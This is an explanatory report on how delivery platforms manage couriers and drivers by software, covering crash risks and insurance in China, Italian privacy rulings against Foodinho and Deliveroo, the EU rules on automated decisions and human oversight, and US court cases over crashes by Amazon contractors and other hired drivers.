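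In its 2023 report on the industry, *中国外卖行业研究报告*, the Hong Kong labour rights group China Labour Bulletin called the official regulation since 2021 belated and the companies' response passive. In early 2025 couriers still often exceeded 25 km/h at busy times. Xing Bin, a professor at Linyi University who had spent a month delivering food, blamed the algorithms.

According to Meituan figures reported by Liang and colleagues, the average time from order to delivery fell by 21 percent between 2019 and 2022. The average distance per order fell by 24 percent and couriers' waiting time at restaurants by 16 percent, so couriers were not necessarily riding faster. However, full-time couriers were delivering more than twice as many orders a day. If their trips shortened by the same 24 percent, each was riding about 60 percent further in a day, which would increase the risk of a crash even at the same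 speed.

In a 2020 survey by a Beijing labour law centre, more than 95 percent of couriers worked over eight hours a day and 28 percent worked twelve. The delivery company SF Intra-city has since begun reminding or forcing couriers to rest for 20 minutes after every four hours of work. Such a rule is easier to check than a promise of reasonable deadlines, because the app already records when a courier is working.

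### Who pays after a crash

Who answers for a crash depends heavily on who employs the courier. Caixin reported that Meituan and Ele.me both stopped building their own delivery workforces in 2017 and turned to labour contractors. One contractor, Quhuo, supplied couriers to both. The 41 billion yuan that Meituan listed as "rider wages" in 2019 went to such firms, which kept a share. Renwu found that neither full-time nor freelance couriers had an employment relationship with the platforms. A later Caixin article contradicts both Renwu and Caixin's earlier report by describing full-time couriers as direct employees of Meituan.

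Hao Zhengxin, a lawyer who advises gig workers, said platforms take essentially no responsibility when a part-time courier is injured. Only some full-time couriers manage to establish an employment relationship that makes the platform pay.

Most couriers therefore relied on private insurance they paid for themselves. Freelancers paid 3 yuan a day for cover that lasted from their first order until midnight, or up to an hour and a half longer if they were still delivering. For full-time couriers, the station chose the policy and deducted the premium from their pay. Jin said many stations skipped the insurance because it was too much trouble.

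A courier who had paid for insurance could also find it useless after an accident. Shi Shen, who told Renwu that he had never run a red light, broke his ankle in July 2019 when a van hit him. The van's driver paid for his treatment. Shi had also been paying 106 yuan a month for insurance that included accident cover, but his account was deleted while he was in hospital because he was not working enough hours. His insurance records disappeared with it, and he could not claim.

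In July 2022 the government started a public scheme for work injuries in seven provinces and cities, and in 2025 extended it to more provinces. Platforms pay into it for each order. An injured courier can claim for medical treatment or disability without first proving who the employer is, and families can claim after a death. The scheme would have avoided Shi's difficulty with the station, at least if the platform kept a record of the order he was delivering.

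The scheme covers couriers, so a pedestrian they injure has to claim against another insurance policy or against whoever is legally responsible. One freelance Ele.me courier took out an online loan to pay a pedestrian's medical bills because the insurer had not paid after a year. In April 2019 a Meituan courier on his first day at work broke the leg of a man named Lin Wei. The station had not yet insured the courier and denied responsibility, saying it had told him to deliver food, not to hit people. It offered to persuade the courier to pay in instalments. The station agreed to cover Lin's medical costs only after his boss, who knew a senior manager at Meituan, got the company to pressure it.

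## Food couriers in Italy and the European rules on automated management

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent the financial police to inspect Glovo's algorithms, whereas China's regulators asked delivery platforms to start by inspecting their own. Over six days in 2022 and 2023, officers questioned staff at Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo in Italy, and looked through its live map and databases. The software ranked couriers with a formula whose weights people had chosen. The Garante's account of it does not mention machine learning.

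### Deliveroo's ranking and the Bologna court

An Italian court had already ruled on a similar ranking at Deliveroo. Couriers booked the next week's sessions on Mondays. Those with the best records could choose at 11 a.m., others at 3 p.m. and the rest at 5 p.m., when few sessions might be left. The ranking combined scores for reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a courier missed a booked session or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead. Participation rose with each session worked at peak times on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings. A courier who joined a strike on a Friday evening could lower their reliability score and miss a chance to raise their participation score.

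Three branches of the CGIL trade union federation sued, and on 31 December 2020 the Bologna labour court ruled that the ranking was indirectly discriminatory. The software treated every missed session alike, whether the courier had overslept, was on strike or had a sick child at home. The court did not accept that this made the software neutral. Deliveroo already made exceptions for couriers hurt in an earlier session and for faults in its own platform, so it could consider the reasons for an absence when it chose to. The judge awarded the unions €50,000. Deliveroo disagreed with the ruling. It had stopped using the booking system about two months earlier.

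The ranking would have been unlawful even if every courier's score had been correct, so checking individual scores would not have revealed the problem.

### Two fines in 2021

Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million on 10 June 2021 (Garante Privacy, *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l*, 2021). According to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021), this was the authority's first decision about couriers. Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021) reported that Foodinho had 19,000 couriers in Italy at the time.

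Foodinho gave each courier an "excellence score", and those with higher scores booked their shifts first. The law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* lists the weights that inspectors found in the first investigation. The right-hand column shows the weights in Florence when the inspectors returned.

| Element of the score | First investigation | Florence, second investigation |
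|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customers' ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Work at times of high demand | 35% | 17% |
| Missed bookings | not listed | 5% |
| Productivity on the platform | 35% | not listed |
| Ratings from restaurants and shops | 5% | not listed |

The authority ordered Foodinho to ensure that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate. Customers' ratings, which can reflect prejudice, nonetheless counted for more than twice as much in Florence afterwards. The weights differ between cities, so the comparison is not exact, but the company still relied on the ratings.

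On 22 July, the authority also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million. The company had recorded couriers' positions every 12 seconds and kept the data for six months, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). The authority found that Deliveroo had not been open enough about how its algorithms assigned orders and shifts. It ordered the company to check periodically that the algorithms' results were correct and accurate, JD Supra reported.

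Foodinho challenged its fine, and a Milan court annulled the decision in April 2022. Italy's highest court overturned that judgment in September 2023 and sent the case back. Foodinho did not pursue it, so the 2021 decision became final. By then the second investigation was almost over.

### The message to Sebastian Galassi

Sebastian Galassi had a fatal road accident on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery for Glovo in Florence. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) reconstructs what the company did next. At 5:57 p.m. on 2 October, its head of external relations received a news agency report that a Glovo courier had died. At 9:01 the next morning, an operations manager told a member of staff to disable the account "as for the others". The software required a reason, but death was not on its list, so the reason was recorded as "other".

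The system then sent a message to Galassi's account. It said that Glovo sometimes had to take measures against users who did not behave properly, and that his account had been deactivated for breaking the terms and conditions. His family gave the message to the press.

Foodinho said that an employee had decided to disable the account so that nobody else could use it, and that the message was the result of human error. The authority rejected the claim of human error. The employee had done what the manager asked, and somebody had configured the software to send the same message whenever an account changed status, whatever the reason. The employee told inspectors that he did not know how the email was generated, since Glovo's Spanish parent company handled that.

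The company also argued that European data protection law does not cover the dead. Italian law does protect some of their data rights, but the authority's stronger answer was that the message affected every courier. A living courier whose account had been suspended could often recover it by answering an accusation or supplying a document. The message did not mention this possibility and went on to discuss the final invoice.

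By February 2024 Foodinho had written new messages, including one for accidents. Nine months later it had still not started using them, and the drafts existed only in English.

A person decided to disable the account and knew why, but the software attached a different reason to the message. Requiring a person to make the decision would not have prevented this. The authority therefore treated the message as a breach of the duties to keep data accurate, treat people fairly and build data protection into a system's design. Its findings about human involvement concerned other parts of the software.

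### How the excellence score rationed work

Foodinho opened new shifts for booking at 4 p.m. on Mondays and Thursdays, starting with the couriers who had the highest scores. The score covered a courier's last 28 days of using the platform and gave more weight to the recent ones. For each element, the software placed the courier on a scale from 0 to 5 relative to everyone else in the city:

5 × (courier's value − lowest value in the city) ÷ (highest value − lowest value).

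Suppose customers' ratings in a city run from 4 to 5. A courier rated 4.8 gets 4 points, and a courier rated 4.2 gets 1. With the weight of 0.33 used in Florence, this 3-point difference changes the total by about one point out of five. The formula turns a small gap in ratings into a large gap in access to work. Like Amazon's list of its slowest pickers, it also guarantees that somebody comes last, however well everyone performs. In 2024 Foodinho said it wanted to drop this step.

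Foodinho maintained that couriers were free to decide when to work. But its own booking data showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so a courier with a low score could find nothing left at the times they wanted. The company had justified its penalty for missed bookings by saying that a no-show harmed couriers who could have used the slot. That is a fair reason for a penalty, but in giving it Foodinho conceded that slots were scarce.

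A court in Palermo ruled in November 2023 that three of the four elements were discriminatory: orders delivered, hours of high demand and missed bookings. The busiest six hours of the week were generally at dinnertime on Saturday and Sunday. Someone who could not work then, perhaps for religious or health reasons, would lose points through no fault in their work.

Once a shift had begun, a second algorithm assigned orders based on the courier's vehicle, location and remaining phone battery, and the distances to the pick-up point and from there to the customer. A human dispatcher would consider much the same things. The authority objected mainly to the lack of any protection for couriers who thought the software had treated them wrongly.

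Couriers could complain about customers' ratings, for instance, but the app did not show which customer or order a rating came from. That would make it hard to contest a bad rating for cold food.

Italian law forbids deactivating couriers' accounts because they refused orders, and Foodinho also said that it never did this. But its deactivation records listed "reassignments", its term for refused or returned orders, as a reason. According to training slides, a courier who gave up every order in a shift lost that shift's "guaranteed" status, which the authority understood as losing the booking. The slides also stated that the collective agreement would let the company remove the guarantee from neighbouring shifts after a single refused order. The company called removing the guarantee a safeguard for the service and denied that it reduced anyone's opportunities to work, which is hard to reconcile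 with taking away a booked shift.

### Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a decision that cuts off their access to work clearly does.

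A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Foodinho claimed the contract exception and argued that it could not have broken Article 22. The authority replied that the exception lifts only the prohibition. A company relying on a contract must still let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, and Foodinho had not arranged this for all its automated decisions.

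Foodinho's main defence was that its decisions were not solely automated. If a person takes part in a decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and all its protections are lost, including the right to ask for human intervention. A company could therefore avoid the rule by paying someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

Guidelines issued by European regulators in 2018 require the person reviewing an automated decision to have the authority and competence to change it, and to consider all the relevant data. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about credit scores that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another party relies on it decisively. Under that reasoning, a courier's case would still fall under Article 22 if a human manager simply followed the score.

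### The Amsterdam test

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the requirement of real human involvement in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. It said that a specialist team of employees had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court disagreed, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. It concluded that the human contribution was little more than symbolic. In the Ola case, it held that the decision to deduct money from drivers' pay was fully automated.

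These rulings suggest that a company has to show who reviewed the case, what that person knew, and whether the person affected had a chance to explain. Showing only that an employee handled the file would not be enough.

Foodinho would have met part of the European rules. When it suspected fraud, it suspended the courier's account and gave the courier six days to reply before making the deactivation permanent. A team read any reply. This was more than the Uber drivers got, but a courier who missed the email effectively lost the account automatically.

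Other decisions would clearly fail. Software blocked accounts with no human involvement when, for example, a document expired or a courier held too much of customers' cash. It did this 53,861 times in 2022, or about 148 times a day. An employee stepped in only when the courier sent proof that the problem was solved.

Foodinho submitted an expert report to prove that people made the remaining decisions. It found 198 manual changes to scores or shifts across Italy in one week. The authority thought this far too few for a workforce of thousands, and pointed out that changing some scores by hand does not mean a person had assigned them. For deactivations, the experts had searched only for records containing an employee's email address. This excluded any deactivations the software made alone, so the search could not rule them out.

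The number of cases staff had to handle is much weaker evidence against the company than the missing records. The experts had reasoned that staff had enough time to consider each deactivation. The authority replied that there were 6,369 deactivations in 2022, nearly 40 percent more per day than the experts had counted, and that staff also had to deal with the blocks. But 6,369 a year is only about 17 a day, which a small team could handle with care. The blocks were automatic, so they took up employees' time only when somebody asked to be reinstated.

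### The €5 million fine

The authority fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024 and counted the company's failure to make significant changes after 2021 against it. Yet both fines come to about €137 per courier, using the 19,000 couriers reported in 2021 and the 36,545 who had been active by the end of 2022. The authority did not calculate the fines this way, but a company comparing them would see little financial penalty for ignoring the first order.

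The instructions that came with the fine may matter more. Foodinho had to let couriers obtain human intervention and contest automated decisions. It had to train the employees concerned and allow them to disregard the algorithm's output, so that they would not simply trust it. It had 60 days to begin checking that its algorithms' results were correct, and another 90 to finish. It also had to prevent customers' ratings from being used in a discriminatory way, and to check this again whenever it changed how the ratings counted.

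The authority also banned Foodinho's facial recognition. Couriers had to take selfies to prove that they had not lent their accounts to someone else. Foodinho suspended the checks in July 2022 because faults in the app registered some attempts as failures and could block couriers who had done nothing wrong. It resumed them in 2023. The company argued that the checks deterred illegal labour brokers. The authority found no Italian law that allowed an employer to use biometric data for this purpose, and noted that a courier could pass the check and then hand over the phone.

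Foodinho's managers did not fully understand the software they were using. The database held a second rating, set at 4.5 for every courier, which staff could not explain to the inspectors. It was left over from an earlier version of the app. The app also recorded couriers' locations when they were not working. *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says campaigners had found some of the same problems by reverse-engineering the app. They urged trade unions, workers' groups and activists in other countries to press their own authorities to investigate, since Glovo supplies the app to its companies there as well.

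From 1 August 2022, Italy required employers to tell workers about automated systems that manage or monitor them. In the first few months, 7,405 people began delivering for Foodinho without this information. The government narrowed the duty to "fully" automated systems in May 2023, and Foodinho said its systems were only partly automated. A Turin court disagreed in March 2024 and ruled that the notice the company had eventually produced was inadequate.

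### The Platform Work Directive

The EU published the Platform Work Directive, which was written for this kind of work, two days before the authority's decision, as Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers platforms that organise work at a customer's request and use automated systems to manage the people who do it. This includes delivery and ride-hailing companies but probably not ordinary warehouses.

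Platforms must tell workers in writing which decisions their systems make or support, what data the systems use, and which factors count most. They must do so by the first working day and again before any significant change. Because the duty covers systems that only support a human decision, Foodinho could not avoid it by calling its software partly automated.

At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its systems' decisions affect workers, and must involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it has to change the system or stop using it. Such an evaluation could catch a ranking like Deliveroo's, in which each score is calculated correctly from a flawed rule.

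Under the directive, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, whereas the GDPR allows a company to automate such a decision and offer human intervention afterwards. Foodinho's automatic blocks would seem to break the directive's rule, even when the courier's document really had expired.

Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that a system made or supported. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. The message to Galassi's account would have been unlawful as a statement of reasons because the reason it gave was false, even though the rule about human decisions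 had been followed.

Platforms must also assess whether their systems increase the risk of accidents, stress or physical strain, and may not use them in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. This rule would be the natural basis for challenging a delivery deadline that a courier can meet only by running red lights. But it protects only people in an employment relationship, while the rules on information and review also cover the self-employed. To narrow this gap, the directive requires countries to presume employment where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, though the platform can rebut that presumption.

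### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to systems that it classes as high-risk. In employment, these include AI systems that assign tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, monitor and evaluate workers, or affect decisions on dismissal and other terms of work. Providers must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Companies that use the systems must appoint competent overseers with the authority to act, and must inform workers before using them.

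Ordinary freight routing is probably not high-risk, because the software decides which lorry visits which warehouse based on distances and delivery times, not on anybody's behaviour. It could become high-risk if it gave the best routes to the drivers with the best records. A system like Meituan's, which learns from couriers' past behaviour to assign orders, would probably be high-risk if a company used it in Europe.

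Many of the systems in these cases might also fall outside the act because they do not meet its definition of AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act applies to a system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output. The act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and European Commission guidance from 2025 excludes some conventional optimisation. Foodinho's score, which determined who could work on Saturday night, was a weighted sum with weights chosen by people, so it may not have been AI in the legal sense. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive do not depend on this distinction, which makes them more useful to a courier.

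Nannini and colleagues argue that language-model agents meet the definition, and that an agent's legal duties depend on its field of use, its actions and whose rights it affects, rather than on how it works internally. An agent that books lorries and one that suspends drivers could have very different duties even if they run on the same model. The researchers also found that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specific to agents by early 2026.

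The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for employment systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Couriers will therefore have to rely on the Platform Work Directive and the GDPR for a year after the directive's deadline.

### The overseer as liability sponge

A law that requires a human overseer may also provide someone to blame. Critics call such a person a "liability sponge", someone held responsible for decisions they had little power to change. The term describes the legal form of Elish's moral crumple zone. Foodinho later blamed the message to Galassi's account on "human error", although the employee had followed an instruction and did not know how the software generated the email. The explanation failed because inspectors could examine the system. Without that access, the authority might have had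 only the company's explanation and the name of the employee.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, objects more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Drawing on a survey of 41 policies, he argues that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies expect, and that requiring oversight can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, public bodies should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

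His evidence concerns governments, but delivery platforms face the same difficulty. If Foodinho had a person review each of its 148 daily blocks for five minutes, the work would take more than 12 hours a day and would need two employees. At ten seconds each, one employee could approve them all in 25 minutes, and a person would still have made every decision.

The argument for oversight duties is that software can lack facts relevant to its decisions. A system that registers a missed shift has no record that the courier was in hospital unless somebody enters it, and a courier with no one to contact cannot get it entered. A person with the power to reverse the decision can at least listen to the courier's explanation. Automatic blocks are also often wrong for simple reasons, such as an unprocessed document, that an attentive employee can spot in a minute or two.

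The European rules address part of the critics' objection by placing the duties on the company. The Platform Work Directive requires that overseers have the training and authority to override the system, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. That should protect an employee who overturns more suspensions than a manager would like. It is less help to an employee who has only ten seconds for each case, unless a regulator can see how long reviewers spend and how often they disagree with the software.

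## Liability for crashes by hired drivers in the United States

Italy's data protection authority could inspect Foodinho's databases without waiting for an accident, but in the United States much of the evidence about how delivery software directs drivers has come out after a crash, when an injured person's lawyers demanded the records. The driver often works for a small firm without enough insurance to pay for a lifetime of care, so the lawyers also sue the larger company that supplied the work. They may argue that this company controlled the work closely enough to be liable for the crash as an employer would be (vicarious liability), or that it carelessly chose an unsafe firm (usually called negligent hiring or negligent selection).

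### Drivers who work for Amazon's contractors

Under Amazon's Delivery Service Partner programme, launched in 2018, small firms hire the drivers who deliver Amazon's parcels in Amazon-branded vans. *Plaintiff's Motion for Directed Verdict on Agency* (Yarborough, Applegate and Heaton, 2023) lists trial testimony about how the arrangement works. The lawyers who wrote it represented Shannon Shaw, a motorcyclist injured in a collision with one of these vans, and chose the evidence that helped her, but much of it came from the contractor's owner, Kelvin Buggs, and from Amazon's own witness, P.J. Bongiorni.

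Each day Amazon divided the parcels among the vans, decided how many went on each route and planned the routes. Buggs agreed that drivers had to deliver in a precise order. His company, MJV Logistics, could split a route between several drivers but could not change it. An app called Flex gave drivers the route and the details of each package, and Amazon's instructions could specify delivery to a customer's back door or garage.

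Other apps measured the driving. Coretex tracked each driver's location and whether they kept to the planned route and pace. Mentor looked for phone use at the wheel, and Amazon also collected data on speeding, hard braking and seat belts. Amazon gave each contractor a weekly scorecard, and could issue infractions to drivers or bar them from delivering. Buggs testified that Amazon removed one of his drivers for running over a dog. Amazon therefore measured the pace of these drivers much as it does in its warehouses, although its contractors employed them. The testimony does not cover the algorithms, so it is unclear how much of this was conventional optimisation and how much was machine learning.

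UPS also sets the order of its drivers' stops, but it employs the drivers, so it can't easily argue that someone else is responsible for a crash on the job. Amazon argues that its contractors are independent businesses. South Carolina courts, which heard Shaw's case, weigh four factors to decide whether a contractor is independent.

| Factor | Evidence that Amazon was in control | Evidence that MJV was independent |
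|---|---|---|
| Direction of the work | Amazon planned the routes and tracked the drivers | The contract called MJV an independent contractor, and MJV could split routes |
| Equipment | Amazon owned the van and paid for the fuel | MJV had to supply the phones |
| Payment | Amazon set the terms on which it paid MJV | MJV paid the driver |
| Power to dismiss | Amazon could bar a driver | Bongiorni said it did so only for "egregious conduct" |

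The label in the contract does not determine whether a company is liable. A company can be liable if it had the right to control the work, even if it did not use that right. A company that asks only for parcels to be delivered by evening is buying a result, but if it also fixes the order of the stops, it is directing how the contractor achieves that result. Bongiorni denied that Amazon controlled MJV's "means and methods", but accepted that MJV and its drivers had to follow certain requirements.

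Kevin Foley, a lawyer who leads a trucking practice in Ohio, compared the arrangement to hiring a cleaning service, telling the ABA Journal for *Lawsuits involving Amazon drivers have brought multimillion-dollar verdicts* that giving a cleaner instructions doesn't make you the cleaner's employer. That is true, but in this arrangement the company also supplies the driver's van, plans the whole working day and tracks the driver by phone, which few customers of a cleaning service do.

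A better argument for Amazon is that some of this control makes the roads safer. If checking for speeding helps prove that a company is the employer, cautious lawyers might recommend checking less. Timothy Lytton, a law professor at Georgia State University, sees a similar tension in the business model, in which companies save money by keeping drivers off the payroll but need control over them to provide a consistent service. Courts could reduce the incentive to stop monitoring by giving more weight to who sets the routes and workload than to who checks that drivers wear seat belts. A company that stops monitoring also risks being found negligent for failing to notice a dangerous driver.

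### More than 90 alerts in South Carolina

The van hit Shaw's motorcycle in September 2021 and left her with a brain injury and damage to her spine and shoulder. The driver, Kevin Blekicki, had worked for MJV for five months. According to South Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Jury returns eight-figure damage award in crash; $44.63 million verdict*, the software Amazon required had recorded more than 90 instances of distracted driving in that time and reported them to Amazon. The instances averaged about four a week. A forensic expert testified that heavy data use on Blekicki's phone, including at the time of the crash, was consistent with watching high-resolution video.

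The route does not seem to have caused this crash. The software mattered because it helped to show that Amazon controlled the work, and because it had recorded alerts about Blekicki that a supervisor at Amazon or MJV could have acted on. Both companies had the power to take him off the road. How bad his record looked at the time depends partly on how many alerts other drivers set off. If 90 was normal, he would have been harder to pick out, but a system is also faulty if it produces so many alerts that nobody acts on them.

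On 7 December 2023 the jury found Amazon vicariously liable for both the driver and MJV. It also found Amazon itself grossly negligent in hiring, supervising and keeping the driver. This second finding concerned how Amazon had handled information that it had or should have had.

The jury awarded $14.4 million to compensate Shaw and $30 million in punitive damages against Amazon. It added punitive damages of $175,000 against Blekicki and $50,000 against MJV, for a total of about $44.6 million. The highest settlement offer had been $1.25 million. The jury imposed nearly all of the punitive damages on Amazon, which had received the alerts, whereas Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone implies that most of the blame would fall on the driver, who was apparently watching videos. No appeal appears to have been reported.

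### A child in Georgia

In Georgia in 2022, a delivery contractor's van hit an eight-year-old boy riding a small electric bike across a residential street, ran over him, and dragged him 21 feet. He suffered a broken pelvis and lost much of the skin on one leg. In *Bradfield v. Amazon Logistics*, his lawyers argued that Amazon had failed to train drivers to look out for children in residential streets and expected too many deliveries in too little time (Shay and Nagle, 2025, *Getting beyond the small, underinsured delivery contractor*). Shay and Nagle, who themselves sue delivery companies, recommend the case as a model.

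Amazon and the contractor, Fly Fella Logistics, answered that the driver had stopped for other children, looked both ways and could not reasonably have seen the boy. They also blamed the boy's father and a neighbour who had agreed to watch him. Amazon argued that the bike, which came from the neighbour's garage, was not meant for children under 13.

After a four-day trial in August 2024, the jury awarded $16.2 million. It assigned 85 percent of the fault to Amazon for negligent training, 10 percent to the driver and his employer, Fly Fella, and 5 percent to the neighbour. *Bradfield, et al. v. Amazon Logistics, et al*, a summary by CVN, a company that films trials, records a separate finding that Amazon had enough control over Fly Fella to be responsible for the driver's conduct.

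The finding on training accounted for much more of the money than the finding on control, which attracted most of the attention. Amazon's own 85 percent comes to about $13.8 million, while the share of the driver and Fly Fella comes to $1.6 million. A company that took on its drivers' training and did it badly could lose a case like this even if it proved that it did not employ them.

Michael Goldberg, who represented the boy, told the ABA Journal that the apps had been enough to prove Amazon's control. His claim is hard to confirm, because juries do not usually explain their verdicts and this one also had as evidence a contract with pages of rules for the contractor. The jury also may not have accepted that the workload was too heavy, since its finding against Amazon concerned training.

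Amazon may not have paid the full amount, because the parties made a confidential "high-low" agreement before the trial, which sets the minimum and maximum a defendant will pay whatever the jury decides. The case has since settled, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the finding on control. A jury's verdict in one county does not bind any other court, which supports Foley's view that the case will not set a precedent.

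### What Amazon conceded in Massachusetts

Malcolm Carnwath was 77 when an Amazon-branded van crossed the centre line of a New Hampshire road in 2024 and hit his car head-on. The driver had allegedly fallen asleep. Carnwath had several strokes, a brain injury and a leg amputation, and needs 24-hour nursing care.

The driver worked for a contractor, Agora Logistics, and Amazon at first denied liability for him. Two weeks before the trial in July 2026, the driver admitted negligence and Agora accepted responsibility for him. About a week later Amazon accepted liability too, "to simplify the trial and conserve judicial resources", according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (2026). The jury therefore decided only how much Carnwath should receive. His lawyers asked for $300 million, Amazon had offered at most $37 million, and the jury awarded $56 million.

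One of his lawyers, J. Tucker Merrigan, hopes that others will cite Amazon's concession in their own cases. They can, but it will probably carry limited weight. Amazon accepted liability "in this case", and a defendant may concede a point because it is expensive or embarrassing to contest. The jury in South Carolina had heard days of evidence about Amazon's apps and alerts before it added $30 million in punitive damages. By conceding, Amazon avoided having jurors hear similar evidence and a finding that it controlled the driver. No appeal appears to have been reported in this case either, though the verdict is recent.

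A trial on liability might have examined how long the driver had been working. Federal rules limit truck drivers' hours, but most of those rules start at 10,001 pounds and most delivery vans weigh less, according to Arnold &amp; Itkin, a law firm that represents crash victims. The main legal safeguard against tired van drivers may be the duty of care under state law, which courts enforce only after someone has been hurt.

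### Cases that went the other way

These verdicts do not show how often Amazon loses, because plaintiffs' lawyers publicise large awards, companies have little reason to announce dismissals, and many cases settle privately. Amazon does not seem to have won any widely covered case of this kind on the question of control. Other companies have won with the same argument. An Indiana judge ruled that a delivery driver was an independent contractor as a matter of law, according to Johnson & Bell, the firm that defended the unnamed company.

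Companies that reach their drivers through an app have won some crash cases and lost others. Barclay Damon's *New York Trial Court Finds Uber Is Not Vicariously Liable* (2024) reports that the ride-hailing company won after arguing that the driver was not its employee and that it had no control over him. In California, an arbitrator found Uber liable for the death of a 23-year-old woman on a highway where her Uber driver had pulled over, and awarded her parents $40 million, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026). An Oregon jury awarded about $16 million against the grocery delivery company Instacart after one of its drivers, who was following directions on her phone, turned across the path of a 74-year-old man on a scooter. The jury found that Instacart had the right to control her actions, according to Law & Crime's *Jury says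 Instacart app 'distracted' driver*. The evidence and the law differ from state to state, so a company using the same app could be liable in one state and not in another.

Software had a more direct part in a Nevada case about Amazon Relay, through which Amazon hires trucks for longer hauls. A truck driver named Altaye testified that he had followed Amazon's navigation into a U-turn he could not complete. His trailer blocked both lanes in the dark until a car hit it. Amazon asked the judge to dismiss the claim, arguing that Relay drivers are independent contractors. The judge refused and ordered a trial, according to Panish's *Summary Judgment Denied; Judge Orders Trial on Amazon's "Relay" Trucking Program* (2025), by the law firm that represents the injured motorist. The motorist's lawyers still have to prove that Amazon controlled the driver. If the testimony is accurate, though, they can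 point to an instruction that led directly to the crash, which the lawyers in South Carolina could not do.

### The truck that hit Shawn Montgomery

A company can also be at fault for hiring a contractor, even one it did not control. In 2017 Shawn Montgomery had stopped his tractor-trailer on the shoulder of an Illinois highway when another truck veered into it. Montgomery lost a leg. The other driver, Yosniel Varela-Mojena, was hauling plastic pots for a trucking company called Caribe Transport II.

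C.H. Robinson, one of the largest logistics companies in North America, had arranged the shipment as a freight broker. Brokers find trucking companies, known as carriers, to move other firms' goods. After agreeing on a price with its customer, a broker earns more on the load if it finds a cheaper carrier.

Caribe had a "conditional" safety rating from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies. The rating means that the agency has found faults in how a carrier manages safety, but the carrier may still operate. Montgomery alleged that Caribe's faults concerned its drivers' qualifications and working hours, its maintenance and its crash rate. He argued that C.H. Robinson knew or should have known that hiring Caribe was likely to lead to crashes.

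He also tried to hold C.H. Robinson vicariously liable, and lost. Under its agreement with C.H. Robinson, Caribe was an independent contractor with exclusive control over its staff and how they worked. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, accepted that this was the true relationship, according to Oyez's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*. The court also held that federal law blocked his remaining claim, negligent hiring.

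### Why federal law did not block the claim

Despite its name, the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act of 1994 also deregulated trucking. To stop states from undoing this, it bars them from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of a carrier or broker. Lawyers call this displacement of state law by federal law preemption. Negligence is a matter of state law, so brokers argued that a lawsuit over their choice of carrier was an attempt to regulate their service. But the act's safety exception preserves each state's authority to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles".

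Two federal appeals courts had let such claims go ahead under the exception, and two, including the Seventh Circuit, had blocked them. C.H. Robinson supported Montgomery's request for the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the Court's docket for *Shawn Montgomery, Petitioner v. Caribe Transport II, LLC, et al* (2025). The federal government argued on the company's side.

On 14 May 2026 all nine justices ruled for Montgomery. *After Montgomery* (Ehrlich, 2026) explains the reasoning in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's short opinion. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the act's ban covered the claim, and asked whether the safety exception still allowed it. Everyone agreed that a duty to take reasonable care is one way a state regulates safety. The remaining issue was whether a duty to choose a carrier carefully is "with respect to motor vehicles". The Court reasoned that the phrase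 ordinarily means "concerning" and that choosing a carrier concerns the trucks that will carry the goods, so the exception applied.

C.H. Robinson objected that such a broad exception would leave nothing for the ban to cover. Barrett answered that states still could not regulate matters unrelated to safety, such as how much a carrier may charge.

The company's best argument came from another part of the act, which bars states from regulating brokers' work on journeys within a single state and has no safety exception. Suppose a broker carelessly hires a dangerous carrier for a load from Chicago to St. Louis, Missouri, and the truck injures someone on the way. That person can now sue the broker. If the truck had been going from Chicago to Springfield, also in Illinois, the act would block the claim. Barrett did not explain away this odd result. "Better to live with the mystery than to rewrite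 the statute," she wrote, as quoted in FreightWaves' *The Supreme Court just told every freight broker*.

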